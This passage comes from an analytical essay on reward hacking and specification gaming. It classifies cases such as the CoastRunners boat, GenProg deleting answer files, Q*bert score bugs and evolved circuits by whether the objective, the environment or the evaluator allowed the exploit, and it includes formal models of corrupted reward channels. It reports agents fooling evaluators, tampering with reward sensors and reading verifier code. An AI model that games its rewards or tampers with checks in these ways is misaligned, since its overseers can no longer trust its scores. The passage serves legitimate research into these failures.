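| StarCraft agents let the game fight | Pays | Stops | Pays | Environment |
| GenProg deletes the correct answers | Pays | Pays | Stops | Evaluator |
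| A robot hand hovers in front of a ball | Pays | Pays | Stops | Evaluator |
| A NetHack agent hallucinates the Oracle | Pays | Pays | Stops | Evaluator |
| The CoastRunners boat circles | Stops | Stops | Pays | Objective and environment |
| StarCraft agents farm shields | Stops | Stops | Pays | Objective and environment |
| A distant move crashes opponents | Stops | Stops | Pays | Objective and environment |
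| A Minecraft agent collects phantom items | Pays | Stops | Stops | Environment and evaluator |
| Carbon atoms share one point | Stops, if the formula is the objective | Stops, if the formula is the environment | Pays | Objective or environment |

Some of these entries rest on assumptions. For GenProg, the assumption is that the researchers meant programs to be able to delete files. If they had meant the answer files to be protected, the intended environment would stop that trick as well. For CoastRunners, the assumption is that the intended environment is the race OpenAI pictured, in which points reflect progress. The game's makers intended the targets to reappear, so if we go by what they intended, only OpenAI's choice of objective was wrong.

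A joint cause does not mean that the test has failed. The trouble comes from the combination, which gives designers two places to intervene.

A solution that depends on its environment doesn't always exploit a simulator bug. The evolved circuit that worked as a radio used signals from nearby computers, and shielding the laboratory would have stopped it, but no simulator was involved. The circuit also passed because the evaluator sampled its output for only 2 milliseconds, too briefly to show that the frequency was fluctuating.

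### How published classifications differ

Researchers who have sorted these cases divide them differently, and they disagree most about fooled evaluators.

| Source | Main categories | Where fooled evaluators go |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | Misspecified fitness functions; unintended debugging | Misspecified fitness functions |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Wrong rewards; false assumptions about the environment; tampering | The hovering hand under wrong rewards; interference under tampering |
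| Dharna and colleagues | Flawed rewards; poorly constrained environments | The hovering hand under flawed rewards |
| *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* | Surface features; shortcuts in reasoning; the evaluator; the environment | Misled judges under the evaluator; camera tricks and rewritten tests under the environment |

Lehman and colleagues treat whatever produces the fitness score as the fitness function. They therefore classify GenProg's deleted files, the organisms that played dead in Ofria's test and the carbon atoms as misspecified fitness, although in the same passage they call the carbon error an edge case in the simulator. Their reason is that fitness functions often leave out what experts know without saying it. That explains Schoenauer's rocks well but the carbon atoms less well, because the physicists did state the right goal and their model miscalculated it.

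Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, so they treat a simulator bug as one way of specifying a task badly rather than as a separate problem. In their example, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Its designers had made false assumptions about the simulated physics, which Krakovna and colleagues call a "failure of abstraction".

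This broader definition is useful outside simulators. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a road-traffic management system whose designers assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes. The mistake is the same, although there is no simulator to repair. The disadvantage is that an engineer who learns that "the specification was wrong" no longer knows what to repair. Krakovna and colleagues restore much of the distinction by listing three separate challenges: capturing the task in a reward, avoiding false assumptions about the environment, and preventing tampering.

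Dharna and colleagues, who include Lehman and Krakovna, use two overlapping categories, rewards and environments, and call the boundary between them "necessarily fuzzy". They put the StarCraft agents that let the game's built-in player fight for them under environments, but add that the case would have gone under rewards if the researchers had fixed it by penalizing agents whenever the built-in player took over. They also put the early hide-and-seek agents that ran away forever under environments, noting that the researchers changed both the environment and the reward.

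*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts cases by what the model exploits, from superficial features of an answer to the tools and records people use to observe the model. It counts both camera tricks and rewritten tests as attacks on the environment. This makes sense for judging how far a model's actions reach, since both change something outside its answer. But it also groups camera tricks like the hovering hand, which a second camera would defeat, with simulator bugs, which need better physics code.

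Using more categories does not necessarily help. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses six, including separate ones for specification gaming, reward tampering and the exploitation of environmental bugs. Some of these categories overlap. The paper classes circling in a boat race as specification gaming and choosing speed over safety as "proxy optimization", although both are cases of a wrong objective.

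Shihab and colleagues also built an automatic detector for each category. The one for environmental bugs flags scores far outside the usual range. Such a score might come from a bug, but the simulator was working correctly when Krcah's toppling creatures scored nearly ten times better than earlier ones. An unusual score is a good reason to look for a trick, but we can't tell from the score alone which part of the set-up made the trick possible.

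### Types of Goodhart's law

Another way to sort the cases uses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest measurements also selects for lucky noise.
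- Extremal: optimization reaches extreme conditions in which the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit.
- Causal: someone's intervention breaks the link between measure and goal, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything.
- Adversarial: another party with different goals exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

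*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* connects these types to faults in AI systems. It classifies the CoastRunners boat as extremal because following the track scores well compared with similar behaviours, but circling, which is far from the behaviour the score was meant for, scores higher. It classifies tampering as causal, and gives the example of an agent that should deliver diamonds but changes the reward function to reward rocks too, which raises its reward without delivering more diamonds.

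Simulator bugs can fit more than one category in this scheme. The scheme counts the environment's code as part of the implementation and associates differences between design and implementation with causal effects, which suggests that these bugs are causal. But the aircraft brake whose enormous force the computer recorded as zero is an extremal case, like the wind gauge, because the score was sensible over the normal range and wrong beyond it.

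Later researchers have applied the labels differently. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) classify the hacks in Terminal Wrench, the collection of tricks by command-line agents. They label programs with no real logic as extremal and agents that read the verifier's code as adversarial. They label solutions that follow the letter of the instructions but not their intent as causal, whereas the earlier mapping treats this kind of specification gaming as extremal.

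In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) are more cautious. They call the four types "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because a symptom alone does not show which mechanism produced it. For example, calling a failure extremal requires evidence that the measure worked under ordinary conditions and broke down under extreme ones.

The labels conflict partly because Goodhart's types describe how a measure diverges from a goal, while the substitution test identifies the part that allowed the divergence. A failure can be classified both ways. The brake was an extremal failure in the environment, and a judge who is reliable on ordinary answers but not on very strange ones would be an extremal failure in the evaluator. Designers could keep the optimizer within familiar conditions in both cases, but they would have to repair the environment in the first and the evaluator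 in the second.

### Three repairs for a hole in a wall

Dharna and colleagues sort cases partly by how researchers repaired them. A small example shows why the repair cannot establish what kind of fault each case involved.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 20 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. The proper route is a corridor of 10 steps, which gives a return of 20 − 10 = 10. A glitch in the collision code lets the agent pass through a wall and arrive in 2 steps, for a return of 18, so the policy with the highest return uses the glitch.

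The designers could correct the collision code, or leave it as it is and deduct c points when the agent goes through the wall. The deduction changes that route's return to 18 − c, so the corridor has the higher return whenever c is greater than 8. They could also change the evaluator so that it does not count arrivals through the wall.

| Change | Return from the corridor | Return from the glitch |
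|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 |
| Delete the glitch | 10 | Unavailable |
| Charge 9 points for using it | 10 | 9 |
| Ignore arrivals through the wall | 10 | −2 |

All three changes make taking the corridor the best policy. In every row, the original fault was in the collision code, because the designers meant the wall to be solid and the objective was already the one they wanted. A penalty in the reward function can cancel the advantage of almost any trick, whatever made the trick possible. Changing the environment can also stop behavior caused by a wrong objective. For example, a designer could stop the CoastRunners boat from circling by removing the reappearing targets, without changing the scoring.

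### Detecting the glitch

Removing the glitch and penalizing its use lead to the same best policy. A programmer can remove it by finding and correcting the faulty code once, but penalizing it requires a program that recognizes every use during training. A program that can do that reliably could often block the move instead. A penalty therefore makes most sense when engineers cannot change the environment, such as a commercial game whose code they do not have.

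A detector that makes mistakes needs a larger charge. Suppose it catches a share q of the trips through the wall and wrongly flags a share f of the trips along the corridor. The average returns are then 18 − qc and 10 − fc, so the corridor is better only if

(q − f)c > 8

The agent can also stand still and earn nothing, so the corridor has to stay above zero.

| Share of glitches caught | Share of corridor trips wrongly flagged | Charge must exceed | Corridor's return at that charge |
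|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8 | 10 |
| 50% | 0% | 16 | 10 |
| 50% | 5% | 17.8 | 9.1 |
| 10% | 5% | 160 | 2 |
| 10% | 6% | 200 | −2 |

In the last row no charge works. Any charge large enough to discourage the glitch also makes the corridor worse than standing still.

An agent may also go through the wall by accident. Roth and colleagues, who planted bugs in games to see which models would exploit them, note that a less capable model may trigger a bug inadvertently. A penalty for using the bug applies equally to accidental and deliberate use, while removing the bug makes it unnecessary to tell the two apart.

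### Learning with and without the glitch

An agent can learn different things from two set-ups that share a best policy, because training may never reach that policy. Suppose only one of the agent's four possible moves is right at each step. An agent moving at random has a 1 in 16 chance of going straight through the wall, but only about a 1 in a million chance of walking the corridor without a mistake, so it will almost certainly discover the wall glitch first.

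With a penalty of 9, the glitch gives a return of 9. That is worse than the corridor but much better than standing still, so an agent that has never completed the corridor may keep using the glitch. A penalty above 8 makes the corridor the best policy, but only a penalty above 18 makes the glitch worse than standing still.

Fixing the glitch removes this trap but does not make the corridor easier to find. The agent may learn nothing unless the designers help it, for example by starting some attempts near the goal.

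A shortcut can prevent learning even when it is not the best policy, as happened with phantom items in Minecraft. A phantom crafting table earned a reward but could not be used to make a wooden pickaxe, so an agent that relied on the glitch gave up larger rewards later. The OpenAI researchers thought this was the main reason one version of their agent failed to learn even the steps leading to a pickaxe. Another version, with the same reward function and the same glitch, had first trained on recordings of people playing the opening minutes of the game, and it did not adopt the trick. It probably had a stronger habit of crafting items properly and could reach the later rewards.

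### Moving to another environment

An agent that learns to take the corridor does equally well in a real building under either repair. If training has not quite succeeded, an agent trained with the penalty may still occasionally go through the simulated wall, and in a real building it would walk into the wall. If the glitch is removed instead, the agent has no reason to learn this behavior, because it can never get through the wall in training.

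Correcting the collision code can also protect other buildings that use the same simulator, whereas a penalty on one wall affects only that wall. If the designers remove the penalty but leave the glitch while the agent is still learning, the return from the wall goes back to 18 and the agent has an incentive to use it again.

Sometimes the shortcut also exists where the agent will be deployed. The real building may have an unlocked door that the agent should not use, or a traffic system may have an unpatched security hole. An agent trained in a simulator without the shortcut has not learned to avoid it. If the designers know about the shortcut, penalizing its use during training at least gives the agent experience of it and a reason to avoid it.

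## Whether "bug" is the right word for these cases

A bug is a mismatch between a program and its specification, the statement of what the program is supposed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* distinguishes bugs, which occur when a program does not meet its specification, from malfunctions, which occur when a machine does not carry out its program. Identifying a bug therefore requires a specification to compare the program with.

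A description becomes a specification only when someone uses it as one. *Computational Intention* (Turner, 2020) illustrates this with the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. The definition is just mathematics until someone decides that a particular program must agree with it. If that program returns 4 for 12 and 18, whose greatest common divisor is 6, the programmer has to change the program. But suppose someone finds an unfamiliar program on a scrap of paper and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. If it returns 4 for the same numbers, the guess was wrong, and the program stays as it is.

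In both cases, the program and the definition disagree in the same way. Calling this a bug implies that the program should be changed, but in one of the cases it is the definition that has to be changed.

### Code, specification and intention

A specification can be wrong. Suppose a customer wants a phone app that blocks nuisance calls, and the specification requires the app to keep a list of call-centre numbers and block them. The app can meet this requirement perfectly and still let through a call centre with a new number. In 1950 Alan Turing called failures of this sort "errors of conclusion", and failures to carry out the program "errors of functioning".

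Simulator bugs are bugs in the ordinary sense of the word. In the video game NERO, robots walked up walls that the developers meant to be solid, so the developers corrected the code.

The CoastRunners score is different because it conflicted only with OpenAI's wish for a boat that raced. *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) classifies errors in computing broadly enough to include a specification that omits something its users wanted, and "malfunction" in the usual sense is only one of its types. But a programmer who hears of a "bug" in CoastRunners will look for a faulty line of code and won't find one.

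Turner's account of how software specifications develop also describes reward functions well. Developers begin with a theory of what their clients want, revise it as they learn more, and eventually adopt it as a rule that the software must obey. A reward function likewise starts as a theory of good behaviour and becomes a rule during training. When Peter Krcah found that his measure of jumping rewarded motionless towers, he went back to treating it as a theory and revised it.

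Some evaluator exploits depend on faulty code, and others on correct code that checks too little. GenProg's empty list is an example of the second kind, because the test had no bug in how it checked the order of the numbers.

The test function that gave full marks when the answer files were missing is closer to a bug, since its author presumably did not mean a missing file to count as a match. People judged the robot hand that hovered in front of a ball, so there was no evaluator code to contain a bug.

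Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) take the stricter view, in *On malfunctioning software*, that software hardly ever malfunctions. They imagine a program that should multiply two numbers but adds them because of a slip in the writing. Every copy adds correctly, so no copy is defective, and the mistake is the designer's. By this reasoning, the aircraft-brake simulator that recorded an enormous force as zero did not malfunction either, because it did the arithmetic that its code and number format required.

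On this view, simulator bugs and wrong objectives both result from human error, but two checks can still distinguish them. Floridi and colleagues recommend asking whether the algorithm satisfies the specification, and separately whether the specification fulfils the intention. A simulator bug fails the first check and a wrong objective fails the second. Researchers often go straight from an intention to code without writing a specification, so they can't do the checks separately, as with the arm that flipped a Lego brick.

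None of these mistakes has to be in the optimizer. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a badly specified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". A faulty algorithm is probably more likely to miss an exploit than to find one.

A bug does not always lead to gaming, either. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that Moriarty and Miikkulainen trained in 1996 to reach points in mid-air. A change to the simulator disabled the arm's main motor, which made evolution take five times as long. The arm still reached the target by repeatedly turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round a little each time.

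### The evolved radio

The circuit that turned into a radio is a harder case because it is unclear whether anything was broken. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second (25 kHz). Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the timing, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Layzell wanted to do without them. The evolutionary algorithm wired ten transistors together through a board of programmable switches and tested each circuit physically.

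Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions, which random wiring almost never produces. After preliminary experiments, Layzell decided that the algorithm had to reward any strong output, even noise, to give evolution somewhere to start. For frequencies above 60 cycles per second, the fitness was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal. A signal that averages 25 kHz but varies between 24 and 26 kHz keeps 92 percent of the reward for frequency. The equipment took 20 samples over 2 milliseconds, which is only 50 cycles at the target frequency.

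Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target. But some high-scoring circuits had a weak output whose frequency changed rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals happened to be steady enough during the 2 milliseconds. The metal tracks on the circuit board worked as an aerial.

The transistors obeyed the laws of physics, and the computers gave off their usual interference. The formula rewarded amplified noise, but Layzell knew that when choosing it. The circuits failed only in that they were not the self-contained oscillators Layzell wanted, and even that standard is awkward to apply, because some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

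Bird and Layzell treat the radio as a discovery because the circuit had acquired a sense that nobody had planned. The experiment can therefore be useful for studying how new senses evolve, even though it failed to produce an oscillator. They know of only one earlier device that acquired a new sense, an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. It grew metal threads in a solution until it could distinguish a tone of 50 cycles per second from one of 100. They argue that a simulation could not have produced either device, because its programmer must decide in advance which outside influences to include.

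### Thompson's circuit

Adrian Thompson's best-known circuit also depended on its surroundings, but it did what Thompson wanted. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson used evolution to design a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit could use 100 cells of a chip that software can rewire, but no clock or other timing parts. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, around 100,000 times faster than the tones vary.

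After about 4,100 generations, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts when the tone changed. Only 32 of the cells contributed to this. Some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. These cells probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

The chip's designers meant its cells to work as logic gates, which are either on or off. As Thompson points out, the evolutionary process had no information about this, and it used whatever the transistors happened to do. No part of the chip malfunctioned, and Lehman and colleagues list the circuit among the unexpected but valid solutions.

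The circuit worked perfectly only across the temperatures the laboratory had reached during the experiment, a range of about 10 degrees Celsius. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7 percent, although another 100 generations produced a perfect circuit there. One could call these limits defects if the task had included other temperatures and chips, but it had not. To get a more robust circuit, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages.

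The same experiment also produced ordinary specification gaming. The fitness function compared the average output for the two tones, and small frequency effects in the measurements gave undeserved points to circuits that simply connected the input to the output. Evolution got stuck on these useless circuits until Thompson adjusted two constants to give them a score of zero. Both the useless circuits and the final one exploited electrical details that a designer would normally ignore, but only the final one told the tones apart.

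### Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. Lehman and colleagues report that an evolutionary algorithm at the University of Freiburg found two bugs in the game. In the first, which was already known, the agent lured an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it. The agent earned points for killing the enemy, and the game did not count the agent's own death, so the agent could repeat this until the run ended.

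The second bug was new. If the agent completed the first level in a particular way, the platforms blinked and the game did not move on to the next level. The agent collected points as it hopped around, and the game's counter, which only goes up to 99,999, rolled over many times. The best known score for such programs rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

The game's makers surely meant the first level to lead to the second, so by their intentions "bug" is the right word. Even the original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug, though people had played the game for decades. This illustrates the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

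The researchers, however, had not written Q*bert. They were using it as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing algorithms, and the objective was a high score. Krakovna and colleagues argue that if the aim is only to test whether an algorithm can achieve a given objective, it doesn't matter whether the algorithm uses a loophole. From this point of view, gaming is "a good sign" because it shows that the algorithm can find solutions nobody had thought of.

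That is a good argument about the power of the search, but it does not make the score a fair measure of playing ability. A score 40 times higher shows that the algorithm found one unusual sequence of moves, but an algorithm that never found it might play the rest of the game better. Researchers who compare average scores across many games would have to decide whether to count the million points.

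### Mistaken assumptions

Krakovna and colleagues think that even when an agent exploits a bug, the real problem is a false assumption by its designers. A simulator bug is only one way for an assumption to be false, and the security hole in their traffic example is another. They are responding to the view that simulator bugs are amusing but irrelevant to the real world, which has no simulator. Such assumptions often concern details that did not occur to anyone, and as tasks become more complex, there are more of these details to miss.

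Turner's account of what gives way helps to explain when "bug" is the better word and when "mistaken assumption" is.

| Case | What disagreed | What gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in NERO walk up walls | The game's code and the idea of a solid wall | The code |
| Krcah's tower scores well without jumping | The fitness measure and the wish for jumping | The measure |
| Layzell's circuits pick up radio signals | The laboratory and the expectation that a steady signal comes from the circuit | The expectation |
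| Thompson's unconnected cells affect the output | The chip and the assumption that such cells do nothing | The assumption |

A programmer can make a simulated wall solid, so if the code lets something pass through a wall that was meant to be solid, the code is wrong. Nobody can correct the physics of a laboratory, so when the designer's assumption about it is wrong, the assumption has to change. Engineers could shield the room or test longer, but they would be redesigning the experiment rather than fixing a bug in the physics.

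The obvious objection is that if every unstated expectation belongs to the specification, then any unwanted result shows that the task was misspecified. Computer scientists were already having trouble with the term "specification" in 1995, when Partridge and Galton's *The Specification of 'Specification'* found no single agreed meaning that stood up to scrutiny.

Floridi and colleagues reject a similar stretching of the word "function". A camera that takes good pictures but overheats has something wrong with it, but they prefer to say that its function is to take pictures and that not burning people is a constraint on how it does so. If the function were to take pictures without burning anyone, it would also have to exclude smoke, bad smells, interference with other appliances and an endless list of other faults. In the same way, the objective for a robot in NERO can be to reach the other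 side, with solid walls as a constraint that the game's code should have enforced.

Not every case involves a false assumption, either. The organizers of the NetHack contest knew that score was an imperfect measure of good play. But false assumptions explain why designers are so often surprised.

### Bug or strategy

So far "bug" has described what the optimizer exploited. People also use the word for the behaviour itself. For example, one person watching a robot wiggle up a wall might say that it is glitching, while another might say that it has found a strategy.

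The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one predicts its behavior from its physical make-up. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was built to do, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing how it works. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent and asks what it would do, given what it believes and wants. A person playing chess against a computer usually takes the intentional stance and expects the computer to choose good moves.

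Someone who takes the design stance toward Q*bert would predict that the second level begins after the first. The bug makes this prediction wrong. If they instead take the intentional stance toward the agent, they would correctly predict that a player who wants points will keep hopping on the blinking platforms. The two explanations do not compete, because "bug" explains why the points were available and "strategy" explains why the agent kept collecting them.

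We can make the second prediction from the design stance as well as the intentional stance, if we apply the design stance to the evolutionary algorithm instead of the game. Engineers built the algorithm to keep whatever scores well, so we can predict that a trick worth a million points will survive once the algorithm has found it.

### Signs of optimization

If optimization produced a strange behaviour, the behaviour should become more common because it raises the score. A random fault has no such connection with the score.

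Evolution can spread a rare trick quickly. In a simple model, controllers that use the trick leave r times as many offspring as the others. Ignoring new mutations and luck, the ratio of users to non-users is multiplied by r each generation. If one controller in 1,000 uses the trick and r is 2, about half of the controllers use it after 10 generations and 99.9 percent after 20. If r is 1, the share stays at one in 1,000.

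Researchers can test this by leaving the bug in place but no longer rewarding its use, for instance by rewarding the robots in NERO for staying on their own side of the wall. If later generations still wiggle up the wall as often, the original reward was not the reason. If the wiggling dies out and returns when researchers restore that reward, selection is the likely explanation.

Recurrence across separate runs is weaker evidence. The NERO robots evolved their wiggle consistently, which makes a freak accident unlikely, but a program with no optimizer involved can also crash at the same point every time. A behaviour may also recur because it is easy to find. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and many reached it by spinning in loops instead of steering smoothly. Lehman and colleagues explain that a very large share of the possible controllers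 produce spinning, while smooth steering needs a delicate balance. Spinning also worked better at high speeds.

A new exploit after each repair suggests more strongly that the faults are related, especially if it raises the same score, because unrelated faults should lower a score at least as often as they raise it. Krcah's creatures went from standing tall to kicking up a foot, Punch's carbon atoms broke a second physical law after the physicists had enforced the first, and Ofria's organisms began to gamble when they could no longer recognize the test. The hide-and-seek agents and the StarCraft agents also found more than one exploit.

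However, these stories are not a random sample. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection, so dull faults that lowered the score were unlikely to be included. The pattern is more convincing within one project, where researchers can record every fault they find. Finding no new exploit after a fix proves little, because the intended behaviour may now score highest. In NERO, for example, the robots walked around the walls once the developers had fixed them.

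### Why twitching looks like a glitch

A twitching swimmer or a robot sliding on its side looks broken because viewers see the movement but not the score. Twitching also resembles what happens when a simulation goes wrong and throws objects about. The hide-and-seek agents that rode a box to the other team's shelter were exploiting odd physics too, but people can easily recognize their behavior as a plan, with a tool, a route and a goal.

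Appearances are a poor guide to whether a system is failing. Partway through Thompson's experiment, the best circuit produced waveforms that "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer", though it was evolving toward a perfect solution. The Q*bert agent seemed to wander aimlessly while it earned its record score.

A brilliant solution can look like a mistake. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that broke a convention players learn as children. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, says in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that players thought the operator might have made an error. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as the flipped Lego brick and say there is no objective way to separate desirable surprises from undesirable ones.

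Researchers also have a practical reason to dismiss odd behaviour. A robot that exploits the simulator doesn't help them answer the question they were studying, so they fix the fault and run the experiment again. Lehman and colleagues write that people often see such results as a frustrating distraction, and that most stories about them had spread only by word of mouth.

### Optimization without intention

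Evidence that a behaviour spread because it scored well does not show that anything intended it. Lehman and colleagues say that evolution "lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity". One of Sims's tall creatures falls over because it is tall, not to gain speed, and it is tall because the algorithm kept the descendants of creatures that had fallen fast.

So the process that selects a behaviour can respond to payoffs even if what it produces cannot. If the developers make a wall solid, an evolved controller with fixed wiring may keep wiggling against it, and only later generations will do something else. An agent that wanted to get past the wall and understood why the wiggle had worked would try another route during the same attempt. Changing route like this would be better evidence of a goal, though a controller could also have evolved a simple rule for changing direction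 when it gets stuck.

Dennett would not have drawn such a sharp line, since he held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail by taking the intentional stance really does have beliefs and desires. But a creature that can only topple has very little behaviour to predict. Rapaport (2019) argues in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs* that programs need not have purposes and that computers need not understand what they do. If he is right, a program can carry out a trick perfectly without understanding what the trick is for.

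Even when a language-model agent exploits a bug, it is uncertain whether the agent intended to. Such agents can change their approach in the middle of a task, but Roth and colleagues note that they can also set off a bug by accident.

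## Whether a learner that sees only scores can tell the difference

Simple learners, including the process that selects an evolved controller, cannot respond differently to a bug than to a badly chosen objective, because they receive no information about what the designers meant. In the framework of *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, for example, an agent receives only observations and a reward.

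### Two learning rules

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is one of the simplest ways to train a policy by trial and error. Write θ for the policy's weights. To raise the expected return, the algorithm needs to know how a change in θ would change the probability of each trajectory. The logarithm of that probability is a sum of three parts:

log P(τ | θ) = log ρ₀(s₀) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

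Only the last part contains θ, so the starting states and the transition function drop out when one differentiates. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, makes the same point about the environment's dynamics. The update, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it, is

θ ← θ + α Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here α sets the size of the update, Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, and ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that makes action aₜ more likely. So the algorithm strengthens each action in proportion to the reward that followed it. The environment determines which states and rewards occur, but the algorithm needs only a record of them.

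Evolutionary algorithms need even less information. They choose the next parents by score, either from the offspring alone or from parents and offspring together, as *Topic Modelling Black Box Optimization* (2025) describes. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) points out that the related methods it studies need only the fitness value of each mutated candidate. They need no information about how the fitness function computed that value.

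Many of these methods ignore even the size of the score. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) describes a common step that ranks N candidates from worst to best and replaces each fitness value with

rank / N − 0.5

Four controllers that score −6, 4, 10 and 18 would get −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. If an overflow error turned the 18 into 18 million, the four values would stay the same.

Neither rule takes the reason behind a score as an input. Suppose two set-ups produce the same observations and scores, with the same probabilities, for every policy the learner might try. The first batch of data then has the same distribution in both, and so does the first update. Because the updated policies match, the second batch also has the same distribution in both, and so on to the end of training. Two runs may still differ by chance, but with the same random numbers they would end with identical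 weights.

The condition must hold for every policy the learner might try, not just the best one, so deleting a glitch and penalizing its use do not meet it.

### One record, three histories

In the earlier wall example, the corridor gave a return of 10 and the route through the wall gave 18. Faulty collision code caused the difference, but any of the three kinds of fault could have produced the same numbers.

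| History | What happens at the wall | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Real gap | The building has a gap there, which the designers copied correctly, but they forgot to forbid the agent to use it | Objective |
| Collision bug | The designers meant the wall to be solid, but the code lets the agent through | Environment |
| Sensor fault | The wall stops the agent, but the goal sensor on the other side fires anyway | Evaluator |

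In all three histories, the agent observes two squares, makes two moves, and collects 20 points minus 2 for the steps. This assumes that the agent observes which square it is on before each move, and that the run ends as soon as it receives the goal reward.

Suppose REINFORCE trains an agent whose only choice is between the wall and the corridor. The agent takes the wall with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so p starts at one half. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, a run through the wall, which returns 18, raises θ by 0.1 × 18 × ½ = 0.9. A run along the corridor, which returns 10, lowers θ by 0.1 × 10 × ½ = 0.5. On average θ rises by 0.2, which increases the probability of taking the wall from 50 to about 55 percent. Practical versions of REINFORCE first subtract a typical return to make the updates less erratic. If they subtract 14, either route raises θ by 0.2.

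A learner that sees only scores does the same arithmetic whether a high score comes from a gap in the objective, a bug in the simulator or a fooled sensor. Dharna and colleagues make a similar point about the StarCraft agents that let the game fight for them. They write that reinforcement learning algorithms "do not differentiate" between engaging with a simulation and exploiting the software around it.

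If the agent could also observe its position after the last move, it could identify the sensor fault, because it would still be in front of the wall, whereas in the other two cases it would be beyond it. But no observation inside the simulator can distinguish the gap from the collision bug. The two programs could be identical line for line, since the only difference is whether the designers wanted a solid wall. The agent would need information from outside the simulator, such as the architect's floor plan, to learn what they wanted.

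Even an observation that reveals the difference may not change what the agent does. REINFORCE, for example, would still strengthen the moves that led to 18 points. An agent that predicts what it will observe next might represent the difference internally. But Everitt and colleagues note in their 2019 work on reward tampering that such an agent has reason to track progress on the intended task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress.

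### A corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give a formal model of a learner in this position. Each state s has a true reward, Ṙ(s), between 0 and 1. A corruption function C, which can differ from state to state, turns it into the reward the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The corruption function returns 1 in the shower whatever the true reward is, and leaves rewards elsewhere unchanged. The same model covers the CoastRunners boat, where the corruption function raises the observed reward around the lagoon.

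The model represents a wrong objective and a broken sensor in the same way, and Everitt and colleagues say that in its standard form the source of the corruption is unimportant. It can also represent a simulator bug if we assign a true reward of zero to passing through a faulty wall. All three histories of the wall then have the same corruption function, which turns that zero into the full reward for reaching the goal.

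Skalse and colleagues also use this generality to question the distinction that *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* draws between tampering with a reward and gaming it. They call the distinction "somewhat imprecise". If the description of a state includes the effects of tampering, a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other behaviour, so failing to penalise it would be a mistake in the reward.

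Everitt, Krakovna and their co-workers prove that without further assumptions, no agent can recover the true reward from the observed one. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 for baking cakes. These may be the true rewards, or the true rewards may be 0 and 0.2, with a channel that reports one minus the true reward. The robot observes the same numbers in both cases, so it behaves the same way. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two cases add up to t whatever it does, so any gain in one case is an equal loss in the other.

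The proof measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the situation from the start. If every combination of true reward and corruption is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

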